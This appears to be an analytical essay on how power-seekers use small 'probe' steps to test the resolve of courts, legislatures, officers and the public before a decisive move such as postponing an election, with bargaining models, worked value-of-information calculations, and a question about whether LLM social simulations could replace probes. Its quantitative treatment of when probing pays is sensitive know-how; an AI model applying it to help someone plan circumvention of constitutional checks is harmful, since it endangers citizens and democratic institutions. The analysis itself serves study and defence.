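# Small steps as tests of opposition strength, and whether AI simulation could replace them

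## Gradual encroachment, hidden resistance and the question about AI

Leaders who want more power than the law gives them often proceed by small steps, and they can use a small step to find out how others would react to a bigger one. Suppose a court orders a president to reinstate a mid-level official whom he dismissed without cause. The president does nothing for three weeks while his staff watch whether the judge threatens anyone with contempt, whether newspapers stay on the story, whether members of his own party complain, and whether the ministry's payroll office quietly obeys the court instead of him. If the resistance is strong, the president can blame a clerk and reinstate the official. If it is weak, he has learned something about what might happen if he ignored a more important order, such as a ruling that he may not postpone an election.

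The refusal in this example is a *probe*, a limited step whose outcome can show the person taking it how others would react to a larger one. The president is a *power-seeker*, a person or small group trying to gain power beyond legal limits. The judge, the editors, the party colleagues and the payroll clerks are *restrainers*, as is anyone else able to block him, including a legislature, an officer corps or a mobilised public. What they would do if he postponed the election is their *private information*, something one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other side does not. Postponing the election would be a *decisive move*, a step that wins or loses control at once and is hard to take back. A power-seeker who misjudges a probe loses an argument over one official, but one who misjudges a decisive move may lose his office or his liberty. Bargaining theory offers a way to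 estimate how much it is worth to him to know the restrainers' reaction beforehand.

The political scientist Nancy Bermeo gave the standard account of the slow route to such power in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). She used the term *executive aggrandizement* for elected executives weakening the checks on their power one by one. She contrasted it with the executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution to gather power "in one swift sweep". She counted five executive coups in the 1990s, including Alberto Fujimori's in Peru, but found that Niger was the only democracy to have one between 2000 and 2013. Aggrandizement happens through legal channels, by referendum, statute or decree, so the leader can present each change as the result of a democratic mandate.

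Her main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A 2004 revision of the penal code allowed journalists to be prosecuted for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. A 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. The pattern also occurs in older democracies. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) described the democratic recession of the past twenty years in the same terms and reported clear signs of it in the United States under Donald Trump's second presidency.

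Bermeo's definition does not require the leader to learn anything from his steps. A gradual pattern is not in itself evidence of probing, because Erdoğan may have wanted each of those laws for its own sake, and leaders have other reasons to go slowly.

### From Rákosi to Schelling

The older name for gradual encroachment is *salami tactics*, meaning repeated limited gains, each too small to provoke major retaliation. The phrase comes from Mátyás Rákosi, who led the Hungarian Communists to power after the Second World War and explained the method to a party training course in February 1952. In *How we took over Hungary*, Rákosi (1952) recounts that the Communists won 17 per cent of the vote in November 1945, against 56 per cent for the Smallholders' Party, but demanded the Interior Ministry and got it. The following March, after more than 40,000 demonstrators had gathered in Budapest, the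 Smallholders gave in and expelled 21 of their own deputies. Further expulsions followed, and Rákosi called this slicing away of a rival party's members salami tactics.

Elsewhere in the address he described something closer to a probe. When the Communists made a demand, he said, "we measured possible reactions carefully", and they began with modest demands so that their opponents would not join forces. They first asked for government control of the banks and only later for the nationalisation of the largest ones. In industry they started with the mines and took four or five phases over several years. TIME's *Hungary Salami Tactics*, a report on the article from the same year, applied the phrase to these rising demands, and that wider sense is the one still used.

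There are good reasons not to rely on the Hungarian case. Rákosi was telling party members how they had won, years after the event, and victors have a motive to present luck as method. *Dark Continent* (Mazower, 1998) argues that commentators imposed the pattern in hindsight on a muddled and opportunistic course of events. (The image itself is older than Rákosi's address. Popik's *Salami Tactics* reproduces a dictionary quotation from June 1947 in which people in Budapest remark that Rákosi has eaten the last of the salami.) The Communists also took control of the entire secret police from the first day, rather than in small steps. According to TIME, Rákosi conceded that no open armed revolt was possible with Soviet troops in the country. A party in that position can misjudge a reaction and survive, but an elected president who still faces independent courts has much less room for error.

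The American economist Thomas Schelling turned the idea into a theory of testing. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he wrote that a child must have invented salami tactics. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. They never see a moment to object, because each step differs so little from the one before.

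Schelling argues that nearly all commitments are vague at the edges. A government that promises to defend a border will not go to war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across it. The promise does not apply below some threshold, and usually nobody has worked out where that threshold lies. A challenger can look for it by testing "the seriousness of a commitment by probing it in a noncommittal way", for example by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If he meets resistance, he pretends the incident was an accident or that a subordinate acted without authority, which heads off retaliation and spares him the embarrassment of backing down. If nobody resists, he continues, expands the operation and treats it as a precedent.

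The president in the invented example does the same thing when he keeps a clerk in reserve to blame. On Schelling's account, when a probe meets no resistance, the challenger learns something about the opposition, and the limits on what he can do always shift in his favour. By the time the next court order arrives, the president has already ignored one without being stopped.

"Salami tactics do not always work," Schelling wrote, citing the Soviet build-up in Cuba as a case in which the challenger failed to notice that tolerance was running out. He suggested that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would fall below the threshold for an American response. He added that a defender that sometimes reacts unpredictably when it need not makes loopholes less inviting, because the challenger can no longer assume that a small trespass is safe.

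In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) gave the concept its modern definition for relations between states, as the repeated use of limited *faits accomplis* (changes made without the other side's consent, which it must then accept or try to reverse) to gain influence without provoking major retaliation. He observed that even a failed attempt can be useful by revealing the rival's interests and willingness to compete. But the approach has a limit, he noted, because the more frequent and brazen the steps, the more the rival will suspect large ambitions and think a response worth substantial sacrifices.

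A salami slice and a probe therefore differ in purpose, though one act can be both. A power-seeker takes a slice to keep it, but he might make a probe just to see the reaction, fully expecting to give back whatever he gains.

Schelling and Maass wrote about governments facing other governments, so applying their arguments to domestic politics needs some justification. A rival state has one leadership that can decide to respond, whereas a president is restrained by many actors who have different powers and often dislike one another. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), who compared sixteen cases of backsliding in Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States, listed the incremental nature of abuses among its causes because small abuses "divide and disorient oppositions". A divided opposition is easier to encroach upon, and its response may also be harder to predict because it depends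 on whether the different parts act together.

### Why a restrainer's willingness is hard to know

Each restrainer can check a leader in a different way. A court can rule against an act and punish those who defy the ruling, although it relies on other officials to enforce its decisions. A legislature can withhold money or remove the leader. A news organisation can publish what he wants to hide, which alerts the other restrainers that there is something to resist. Officers and civil servants can refuse orders, which is often the most direct check because a leader can do very little alone. Members of the public can protest, strike, or vote him out if elections are still held.

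An outsider can read about most of these powers in the constitution but cannot easily tell whether their holders would use them. Judges do not usually announce how they would decide a case that nobody has brought, and a general who listed in advance the orders he would refuse would probably lose his command. Many restrainers have never faced the choice, so an outsider cannot infer from their past conduct what they would do.

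Willingness also depends on what people stand to lose. In Turkey, as Bermeo explained, media outlets often belong to holding companies that need government contracts, so journalists have to choose between speaking freely and having a job; more than eighty were fired during the Gezi Park protests of 2013. To predict whether a Turkish editor would print her opinion of the government, an observer would have to know that opinion, how much she was prepared to lose, and perhaps how much her employer was prepared to lose.

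People may also hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran based a theory of revolution on *preference falsification*, which means misrepresenting one's views in public because of social or political pressure. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) argued that East Europeans who concealed their dislike of communist rule had "misled everyone, including themselves" about the chances of an uprising. Governments that people privately despised looked invincible. Opposition could grow explosively in 1989 once enough people lost their fear of showing it, and Kuran predicted that revolutions would keep surprising the world for the same reason.

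In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Cass Sunstein on Abrupt and Unpredictable Social Change* (2019), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes people as having different thresholds for joining a protest. Some will join once one other person has moved, some need two, others need hundreds or thousands, and the "infinites" will never join. Other people's thresholds are very hard to observe, and Sunstein thinks we probably do not know our own. Some participants in the Iranian Revolution were amazed to find that they had taken part.

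If that is right, the usual account of private information needs to allow for cases where the restrainer's resolve is not yet settled. The account assumes that the restrainer knows its own resolve and hides it from the power-seeker. But a colonel may sincerely believe that he would obey an unlawful order, and discover that he won't only when he has received it and two fellow officers have already refused. No opinion poll or informer could have revealed this the week before.

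It is uncertain how far this applies to democracies. Kuran and Sunstein drew their examples from dictatorships, where speaking honestly was dangerous. Surveys of ordinary voters should be more accurate where people can criticise the government without much fear. Officers and officials probably still hide their views, because their careers depend on appearing loyal, and everyone may become more guarded as a leader removes protections one by one.

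### What an AI simulation of reactions is

A power-seeker who does not want to risk a probe might now think of asking a large language model how people would react. Developers train this kind of program on enormous quantities of text to predict how a passage continues, and it can answer questions in the manner of a person whom the user describes. The user might describe a 54-year-old teacher in a small town who voted for the president and mostly watches state television, then ask whether she would join a demonstration if he defied a court. Repeating this for several thousand described people, in proportions that match the population, produces something that looks like an opinion poll. Researchers call this *silicon sampling*. The model can also answer as a judge, editor or brigadier whom the user describes.

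A more elaborate kind of simulation lets the characters affect one another. Each character is an "agent", a copy of the model with its own description and often a memory of earlier events. The agents exchange messages over many rounds, and the user looks for a collective result such as a shift of opinion. *PolicySim* (2026) fed news events in chronological order to simulated social-media users. The seventh round included a wave of large protests demanding federal action to restore abortion rights. The agents' average stance fell quickly at first and then climbed, which *PolicySim* presents as the expected course of public opinion. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets policymakers change something in a running simulation and compare the branches that follow.

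This research is intended to help with ordinary policymaking. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) starts from questions such as whether a carbon tax would reduce driving or people would absorb the cost. But predicting how a population would respond to a proposed policy is, in form, the same task as predicting how it would respond if the government defied a court order.

Plausibility is a poor guide to whether the answers should be believed. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that developers mostly optimise and check these agents for staying in character, and that an agent can produce a convincing transcript while reaching its decisions in the wrong way. They add that much collective behaviour depends less on what people say to each other than on rules, incentives and enforcement, which many simulations leave out or reduce to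 a line in the prompt. For a simulated protest, the missing parts would include the police, the ranking of posts on social media, and the timing of court hearings.

### The two questions

The first question is whether a power-seeker could learn from a simulation what he would otherwise have to learn from a probe. This depends partly on how accurately the simulation predicts the reactions of the public and of the much smaller groups of judges, legislators, officers and editors who may determine whether a decisive move succeeds. It also depends on how much can be known in advance, since some of the people who could restrain him find out how firmly they will resist only when the moment comes.

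The second question is whether decisive moves would then be less risky for those who make them. A probe takes place in the open, so restrainers can learn from it too. They see the ignored court order and may start to organise. A simulation can be run in private without warning them, which would remove one of the few advantages that gradual encroachment leaves them. However, a president who learned from an accurate simulation that the army would refuse him might never make the attempt. If he trusted an inaccurate one, he might try and fail, doing great harm to himself and the country.

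## What a test of the opposition is worth before a decisive move

Political scientists have studied opponents of unknown resolve mostly in relation to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments ever fight when both sides could avoid the losses of war by settling beforehand. He illustrated this with two people dividing $100. If they fight instead of bargaining, it costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average ($50 minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

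His explanation for war has two parts. Governments may be unable to bind themselves to keep a bargain, and each has private information that it has a motive to misrepresent to get better terms.

In Fearon's model, one state seizes a share *x* of a disputed territory, and the other either accepts the seizure or goes to war to reverse it. Let *p* be the first state's chance of winning a war, and *c* the second state's cost of fighting, measured as a share of the territory. The second state keeps 1 − *x* if it accepts the seizure and expects 1 − *p* − *c* from a war, so it fights whenever *x* is larger than *p* + *c*. If the first state knew *c*, it would seize exactly *p* + *c* and nobody would fight. If it does not know *c*, "the larger the grab, the greater the risk of war", although a larger grab is also worth more if the second state accepts it.

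Suppose, for example, that the first state would win a war half the time, at a cost to itself of a tenth of the territory, and that *c* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4. Seizing half the territory carries no risk of war, and each further percentage point adds 2.5 points to the risk. The first state does best on average by seizing 65 per cent, knowingly accepting a 37.5 per cent chance of war. The lecture outline *The Causes of War* lists this as the *risk-return trade-off*.

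If the other side lets the 65 per cent seizure stand, the first state also learns that *c* is at least 0.15. This is *screening*, which means making an offer or demand that strong and weak opponents answer differently, so that the answer reveals which kind the opponent is. In Fearon's model the first state can screen its opponent only by risking war. A power-seeker who uses a probe is trying to learn the opponent's strength with less risk, before he makes his main demand.

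Asking the opponent would be easier than testing it, but Fearon found that this does not help. When he added a stage to the model in which the second state can announce what it would fight for, the first state ignored the announcement and seized as much as before. If a tough announcement led the first state to seize less, every opponent would make one, however unwilling it was to fight. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, an opponent has to do something that a less resolved one would avoid, such as mobilising troops.

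A president who asks around before postponing an election has the same difficulty. An opposition leader will threaten a general strike even if she couldn't organise one, and a brigadier who wants to keep his command will promise obedience whether he means it or not.

### Where the comparison with war fails

Fearon treated each state as a single actor with one level of resolve, but a probe usually tests only some of a president's restrainers. If a judge threatens an official with contempt, the president learns something about the courts but very little about the army. In this section, an opposition is "strong" if enough of the restrainers would act together to stop a decisive move, and "weak" otherwise.

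In Fearon's formal model, the first state takes what it wants and waits, without offering anything. A president who defies a court also offers it nothing, so the lack of an offer is a weaker objection to the comparison than it looks. The difference is that domestic politics lacks a settlement that both sides would prefer to a fight. A court cannot lawfully agree to let the president ignore one ruling in five, and if it did, he would find it easier to ignore the other four. Fearon describes a similar problem with territory of military value. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns suspected he would use them to press for more.

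Fearon also assumed that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like. He doubted that many issues are indivisible by nature, since the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. But he accepted that some of these solutions are unworkable in practice, such as alternating two princes on the Spanish throne. A constitution is only partly divisible. A leader can capture a court a few seats at a time, as Erdoğan's reforms show, but an election result either stands or it does not. In Fearon's model, a state that fears war can lower the risk by seizing less. A president who wants to annul an election cannot do this, so to reduce his risk he has to learn more about his opponents first.

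Fearon notes that in a well-ordered state, the threat of reprisal by a central government makes organised violence very dangerous to attempt, while nothing similar protects states from each other. But when the head of that government breaks the rules, nobody can be sure that the reprisal would come, so in this respect the comparison with relations between states is better than it first appears.

### A worked example

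Suppose a decisive move gains the power-seeker 100 if the opposition is weak and loses him 200 if it is strong. Doing nothing gives him 0. These invented numbers measure how good or bad each result is for him, not for the country.

His *prior* is the probability he gives to a claim before seeing new evidence. If *w* is his prior that the opposition is weak, the expected value of the move is 100*w* − 200(1 − *w*), or 300*w* − 200. This is positive only when *w* is above 2/3, because he could lose twice as much as he could gain.

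Now suppose he makes a probe first, and the embarrassment and lost goodwill reduce his payoff by 5. A weak opposition lets the probe pass 90 per cent of the time; in the remaining cases a judge or newspaper happens to make a fuss. A strong opposition lets it pass 30 per cent of the time, because even determined opponents overlook things or save their strength for something bigger.

At a prior of 0.6, the untested move has an expected value of −20, so without a probe he does nothing. To see what the probe changes, imagine 100 situations like his:

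- In 60 of them the opposition is weak, and 54 of those let the probe pass.
- In 40 the opposition is strong, and 12 of those let it pass.

The probe therefore passes in 66 situations, and the opposition is weak in 54 of them. His *posterior*, the probability he gives to the claim after the evidence, rises to 54/66, or about 0.82. That is above 2/3, so he goes ahead. In the other 34 situations the probe meets resistance. The opposition is weak in only 6 of those, so his posterior falls to about 0.18 and he gives up the idea. He succeeds 54 times and fails 12 times, for a total of 5,400 − 2,400 = 3,000, or 30 per situation. Subtracting 5 for the probe leaves the plan worth 25 per situation.

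The *value of information* is how much learning something before a decision improves the outcome on average. Here, the probe's information is worth 30 before subtracting the cost of the probe. Knowing the opposition's strength for certain would be worth 60, because he would make the move in all 60 cases where the opposition is weak and in no others.

With a prior probability of 0.8 that the opposition is weak, he would make the move without any test. The move would be worth 40 to him and would fail 20 per cent of the time. If he probes first, then in 100 cases 72 of the 80 weak oppositions and 6 of the 20 strong ones let the probe pass. After a quiet reaction, the probability that the opposition is weak rises to 72/78, or about 0.92. After resistance it falls to 8/22, or about 0.36, and he holds back. Probing first raises the value of his plan from 40 to 55.

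| | Prior 0.6, no probe | Prior 0.6, with probe | Prior 0.8, no probe | Prior 0.8, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He attempts the decisive move | 0% | 66% | 100% | 78% |
| He attempts it and succeeds | 0% | 54% | 80% | 72% |
| He attempts it and fails | 0% | 12% | 20% | 6% |
| Expected value to him | 0 | 25 | 40 | 55 |

The probe makes the leader better off at both priors, but it has opposite effects on the country. At 0.6 his uncertainty would have kept him from moving against the constitution, and the probe removes much of that protection. At 0.8 he would have acted anyway, and the probe sometimes leads him not to. Some of the attempts he gives up would have succeeded, because 8 of the 80 weak oppositions happened to resist the small step. So information can raise or lower the number of attempts, depending on what he would have done without it. To judge whether a probe has made a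 decisive move more likely, an observer needs some idea of how confident the leader was beforehand.

More generally, a plan with one probe is worth 150*w* − 65. That is better than doing nothing when *w* is above about 0.43, and better than an untested move when *w* is below 0.9. The probe helps the leader most at the break-even point of 2/3, where he has no reason to prefer an untested move to doing nothing. A leader who is 95 per cent sure that his opponents are weak will not think the test worthwhile. An overconfident leader may therefore go straight to the decisive move, so the absence of small tests is not a sign of safety.

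Resistance is also stronger evidence than silence in this example. A strong opposition is seven times as likely as a weak one to resist the probe, while a weak opposition is only three times as likely as a strong one to let it pass. Silence is weaker evidence because the example assumes that strong oppositions often fail to react to small steps. If they reacted nearly every time, the power-seeker could learn much more from silence.

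The example treats the two pass rates as fixed, but a weak opposition that expected a test might bluff. Si and Zhou (2026) show in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* that improving an already precise test can make it less accurate, because more of the weak then try to pass as strong.

### Testing more than once

A power-seeker who gets a quiet reaction can probe again. Suppose the prior is 0.6 and he makes a second probe whenever the first passes, going ahead only if both pass. The plan is worth about 33 instead of 25. He attempts the decisive move in 52 per cent of cases instead of 66, and fails in fewer than 4 per cent of cases instead of 12.

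This assumes that the second reaction is independent of the first. A second test is informative if a judge let the first breach go because she was on holiday. But if she is saving her authority for a more important case, she will probably let the second go too, and the power-seeker will become more confident without having learned much.

Successive steps also tend to grow, and *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski, 2023) offers a formal model of why they might. In the model, a proposer makes a demand in every period, and a receiver either accepts it and continues the relationship or quits for good. Only the receiver knows how much she would lose by quitting, and so how much she will put up with.

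The economist Jean Tirole showed in 2016 that if the receiver's limit never changes, the proposer has no reason to ask for more after an acceptance, even though it shows that she will put up with at least that much. Suppose her limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3. A demand of 1 is safe and brings in 1. A demand of 1.5 makes her quit a quarter of the time but brings in 1.125 on average, and no other demand does better. Once she has accepted 1.5, the proposer knows that her limit is between 1.5 and 3. But a receiver with a limit below 1.5 would have refused a higher demand too, so ruling out that possibility does not change the balance between the extra gain and the extra risk of asking for more. He therefore keeps demanding 1.5 and learns nothing more about her after her response to the first demand.

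Gieczewski's contribution is to add small, temporary shocks to what the receiver will put up with, which the proposer cannot see when he makes his demand. It now pays him to push slightly beyond the largest demand that is certain to be safe. A slight push makes the receiver quit only if she is already very close to her limit and is also having an unusually bad day. If each of these has a chance of about 1 in 100, the chance of both is about 1 in 10,000, while he collects the gain almost every time. If she accepts, he is in the same position at a slightly higher level, and it pays him to push again. In the simplest version of the model, where the receiver thinks only about the present, he continues until she quits, and she eventually does so with probability 1. Each risk was worth taking when he took it. (To see how quickly such risks add up, consider that twenty steps with a 5 per cent chance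 of a break each give a 64 per cent chance of at least one.)

The demands can rise unevenly. If the receiver's limit probably lies within a narrow range, the proposer moves through that range slowly and jumps across ranges where the limit is unlikely to lie. A long series of tiny steps can therefore end in a large one even though the proposer's aims have not changed. Observers who see a leader abruptly speed up may be too quick to conclude that he has become more radical.

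The result is less general when the receiver looks ahead. If the proposer can commit himself to a schedule of demands, she is certain to quit eventually only if she is less patient than he is. A receiver who is at least as patient may quit early because of what she expects later, and this restrains him. If he cannot commit himself, she may be able to enforce a bright line, because she would infer from a crossing that much worse demands are coming. But this works reliably only if she can see exactly what he meant to demand. When she can't, a deliberate trespass looks like an accident, and Schelling's challenger relies on this when he blames a subordinate. Gieczewski also finds that the main results hold if the receiver can choose from a limited set of responses short of quitting, such as sanctions that carry some risk of a break.

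In slides from December 2023, Gieczewski lists conditions that would reduce this kind of escalation: the receiver's preferences are stable, the proposer can observe what is affecting those preferences, and the receiver understands what the proposer intends. He was looking for ways to avoid a break, which makes sense when a break means war. But for a defender of a constitution, the worst outcome could be that the restrainers never break with the leader.

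The model also does not imply that they eventually will. Its receiver can quit as easily in the hundredth period as in the first, whereas a judge the president has dismissed can no longer rule against him. Fearon's 1996 model of gradual concessions is closer to executive aggrandizement because each concession weakens the side that makes it. Gieczewski marks his manuscript as preliminary and incomplete, and leaves several cases without commitment unresolved. Its most useful point for judging probes is probably that when people's tolerance varies from week to week, one quiet reaction does not settle where their limit is, and a power-seeker can have good reason to keep pushing until he finds out.

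### What restrainers learn from a probe

A probe also gives information to the people it tests. In his chapter *The Scope of Demands*, Trager argues that an opponent can learn from the size of a demand, and that words alone can convey more than Fearon's model allows. In 1859 the European powers proposed that Austria pull its troops back from the border while Piedmont-Sardinia demobilised. Austria privately insisted that Piedmont demobilise first. This larger demand was only words, and Austria might have been bluffing, yet the British ambassador concluded that there was no hope of an Austrian compromise. Trager thinks the ambassador reasoned sensibly, because Austria had given up a compromise it could probably have had without fighting, which would have been foolish for a government unwilling to fight.

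The argument holds only if both sides gain something from a peaceful settlement and a larger demand is more likely to be refused, even when the threat behind it is credible. Fearon's model does not meet the first condition, because the side facing the threat keeps the whole benefit of avoiding war. That side concedes just enough to make the side making the threat indifferent between peace and fighting, so the threatening side gains nothing by being believed, even if it is willing to fight. Trager expects the two sides to share the benefit more evenly in real negotiations, which often involve a few distinct options or need both sides to act.

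In Trager's model, a state that demands only a moderate concession reveals that it would settle for one, which makes its opponent think it more likely that the state would settle for even less. The state may still make the moderate demand because it might get nothing if it asked for everything.

Some historical evidence supports this kind of reasoning, though it was not the main way diplomats learned things. In internal British government documents from 1855 to 1914, almost 5 per cent of the inferences from private diplomacy rested on the observation that a high demand risked making negotiations fail. Another 12 per cent treated an offer of concession as sincere.

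If a probe is a small demand, it may make the power-seeker look hesitant. A restrainer who thinks the power-seeker will retreat if challenged has more reason to challenge him. Reich, a political scientist at Yale, has a similar theory about states, in which resolved governments don't send costly signals, so others see an investment in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation.

I would not take the comparison far, because Trager was writing about demands that both sides recognise as demands, while a probe is often useful because nobody can be sure it was a probe. A small step can also suggest large ambitions, as Maass observed of salami tactics. A judge whose order the president has ignored might conclude that he is timid or that he is preparing to ignore something more important, and either conclusion gives her a reason to respond.

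The worked example assumed that an opposition that was weak before the probe stays weak afterwards. Suppose instead that the ignored order alarms some of the weak oppositions that let it pass, and that they organise in time to defeat the decisive move. At a prior of 0.6, the probe is no longer worth making if this happens in more than about 15 per cent of those cases. At a prior of 0.8, where the power-seeker could have moved without warning anyone, the threshold is about 7 per cent.

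## How to tell a probe from a step taken for other reasons

A judge whose order the president has ignored would want to know whether he was testing her response. If he was, her response will affect what he tries next, but if he had another reason, he may carry on whatever she does. A small step isn't necessarily a test. Political scientists have built several models in which leaders move gradually even though they have nothing to learn about their opponents.

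### Gradual steps with nothing to learn

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) presents the starkest of these models. One state seizes some territory in each period, and the other either accepts the loss or fights a war that eliminates one of them. The territory each side held in the previous period determines its chance of winning. Unlike in Fearon's 1995 model, each side knows exactly how much harm a war would do to the other.

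Suppose that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that both sides value next year at 90 per cent of this year, and that a war would do the defender damage equal to losing two years' control of the whole territory. Putting the war off for a year reduces that damage by a tenth, or 0.2 years' control. If the defender permanently gives up two percentage points of territory, it loses 0.02 years' control each year, which also comes to 0.2 over all future years after discounting. The aggressor therefore takes exactly two points every year, and the defender never has a reason to fight. An aggressor that begins with half the territory has all of it after 25 years.

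The aggressor could have planned all 25 steps beforehand, though an outsider who saw it take cautious, unopposed steps might conclude that it was testing the opposition. If both sides valued next year at 95 per cent of this year, the annual step would shrink to half a point, so very small steps may reflect patience rather than doubt. Fearon suggests that the model could also describe a dictator bargaining with an opposition over civil liberties. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo, 2023) develops a domestic version in which a ruler's power is his chance of defeating the opposition in a conflict, and he gets opportunities to increase it over time.

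In a democracy, a leader may take small steps to build up protection from the voters. *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2023) defines backsliding as a process in which the government "takes every opportunity" to make itself harder to vote out. Each success raises the leader's chance of staying in office against the voters' wishes, and he keeps the advantage he gains. Luck partly determines the size of each gain, so his progress can be uneven even if his plans never change. A popular leader backslides because voters expect any replacement to be worse and knowingly tolerate it, while a very unpopular one backslides because he expects voters to reject him anyway.

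*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a review of formal models, summarises Howell, Shepsle and Wolton's (2023) explanation of why a legislature might keep granting an executive powers that it could refuse. The legislature thinks it may want a strong executive in a future emergency, so it accepts a modest extension of his authority. When he asks for more, refusing achieves less than it would have at the start, because he keeps the powers he already has. The legislature may therefore give way again.

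Some evidence suggests that one step leads to another in this way. Cheung (2024), in *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, studied 386 authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2004 and found that the methods a leader had already used helped predict what he did next, beyond what outside circumstances could explain. Cheung compares this to chess, where each move opens up new ones. But a leader who learned from each step would produce much the same statistical pattern, so the finding does not rule out probing.

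A leader may also go slowly to hide what he wants. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2021) imagine voters who face either an ideologue, who wants to change policy, or a "closet autocrat", who wants power for its own sake. The voters would accept some institutional reform from the ideologue but can't tell the two apart. In Grillo and colleagues' simplified version, if the voters' ideal amount of policy change is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, they will tolerate a reform of up to about 0.73 when they see a 10 per cent chance that the leader is an autocrat, and up to about 0.53 when they see an even chance. In the relevant equilibrium, both kinds of leader ask for the most that voters will accept. The autocrat already knows this limit, and he moderates his request to hide his aims rather than to test the voters.

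The last rival explanation is the easiest to mistake for probing, because the leader advances and then retreats. *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo and Prato, 2021) models an incumbent who first chooses whether to challenge a democratic norm and then how far to go. Most citizens dislike the challenge and expect worse to follow. If he then holds back, they judge him against what they had feared and are relieved.

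Suppose that a leader who challenges a norm but holds back still does a fifth of the damage of going all the way, and that citizens give the gap between the damage they expected and the actual damage half as much weight as the damage itself. If they had expected, on average, more than three-fifths of the full damage, holding back makes him more popular than if he had never challenged the norm. He gains because people object to backsliding, and he could have known in advance how they would react.

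One of Grillo and Prato's examples is Boris Johnson's suspension of the British Parliament, which he obtained on 28 August 2019 and which the Supreme Court ruled unlawful on 24 September. His net approval fell from −7 per cent in late July to −18 per cent in mid-September, then rose to +2 per cent by the end of October. These figures fit the theory, but Johnson retreated because the court had ruled against him, and he also reached a new Brexit agreement with the European Union that October. Voters may not feel relief, either. In Yeung's experiment, 4,234 Americans judged a politician whose violations unfolded step by step, and a majority were willing to vote him out.

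Grillo and Prato contrast their theory with one in which leaders challenge norms to test a public whose views are uncertain. They argue that if testing were the motive, challenges should be very rare where politicians already know what citizens think from social media and big data. This argument is close to the question about AI simulation, but the prediction seems too strong. Data about citizens is little help in predicting how a constitutional court or a brigadier would act, and a leader who no longer needs to test anyone might still make the decisive move.

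### Who is uncertain in the models

In their review, Grillo and colleagues present a general model of backsliding and fit the other models into it. A restrainer can oppose the leader's initiative at some loss to herself, and if she does, the initiative fails with probability *q*. They call *q* the strength of the restrainer and treat it as a fixed number that the leader knows.

This assumption rules out probing. If *q* is 0.4 and the restrainer blocks an initiative, the block is bad luck and gives the leader no reason to revise his view of her. He may well try again, particularly if he loses little by trying. Howell and Wolton (2018) describe an informal route to greater power that the leader can try at no loss to himself and that the restrainer blocks with a fixed probability. A leader who takes this route repeatedly would appear to be testing the restrainer but would learn nothing about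 her strength.

The leader cannot learn *q* in any of the models in the review, as Grillo and colleagues summarise them. In most of those with hidden information, other people are uncertain about the leader. Voters do not know his motives in Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg's model or his ideology in Grillo and Prato's. In Miller's (2021), an opposition leader gets an imperfect signal of whether the incumbent is subverting democracy, and the public has to decide whether to believe her call to mobilise. Jelnov and Senkov's model, in *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*, sounds much like a probe, because a restrictive policy that neither the opposition nor the citizen protests against leads to authoritarian rule if the incumbent is a would-be dictator. But here too the uncertainty is about the incumbent, whose motive the opposition and the citizen don't know.

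Some models outside the review do make the ruler uncertain. In *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (2013), an incumbent sees an election result, which is a noisy signal of public feeling, and then decides whether to leave office or risk protests. He learns from the election rather than from an encroachment. In *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush 2019), a ruler who can't be sure of his citizens' support stops repressing the opposition, partly because the danger may bring his supporters out to defend him. He finds out how strong his opponents are, but only by risking his rule, which he loses if he has overestimated his support.

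Gieczewski's bargaining model comes closest to describing probing, since its proposer learns about the receiver's limit from what she accepts, but it was not designed for courts or legislatures. This gap in the theory does not show that leaders seldom probe, because modellers may have left out the leader's uncertainty to keep the mathematics manageable or to focus on why voters fail to stop him. But the standard models explain gradual backsliding without probing, so anyone who calls a step a probe has to support the claim from the details of the case.

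### Four signs of a probe

A probe has to hurt the power-seeker much less than a failed decisive move would, so we would expect it to be a step he can deny or reverse. Finding such a step counts against the explanations in which he is gathering strength, since a leader who wants a new power to use it has little reason to take it in a form he can easily lose. It doesn't count against the other explanations, because a closet autocrat also likes steps that look innocent, and a leader hoping for relief has to be able to back down.

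The step should also affect a restrainer whose reaction is uncertain and would matter to the larger move. A president who worries mainly about the army, for example, needs a step that involves soldiers. Acting against an opponent everyone knows is helpless may benefit him, but he would learn almost nothing from it.

If a leader takes a small step to learn how strong the opposition is, what he does next should depend on the reaction. In Fearon's example it does not, because the aggressor takes two points a year on a schedule that both sides could have worked out. But the next step can depend on the reaction for other reasons. A leader whose bill fails in parliament stops because he has lost the vote, and a leader who meets no opposition may go further because the first step made him stronger. The most informative cases are therefore those in which a step gave the leader no new power and he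 still became bolder after a quiet reaction.

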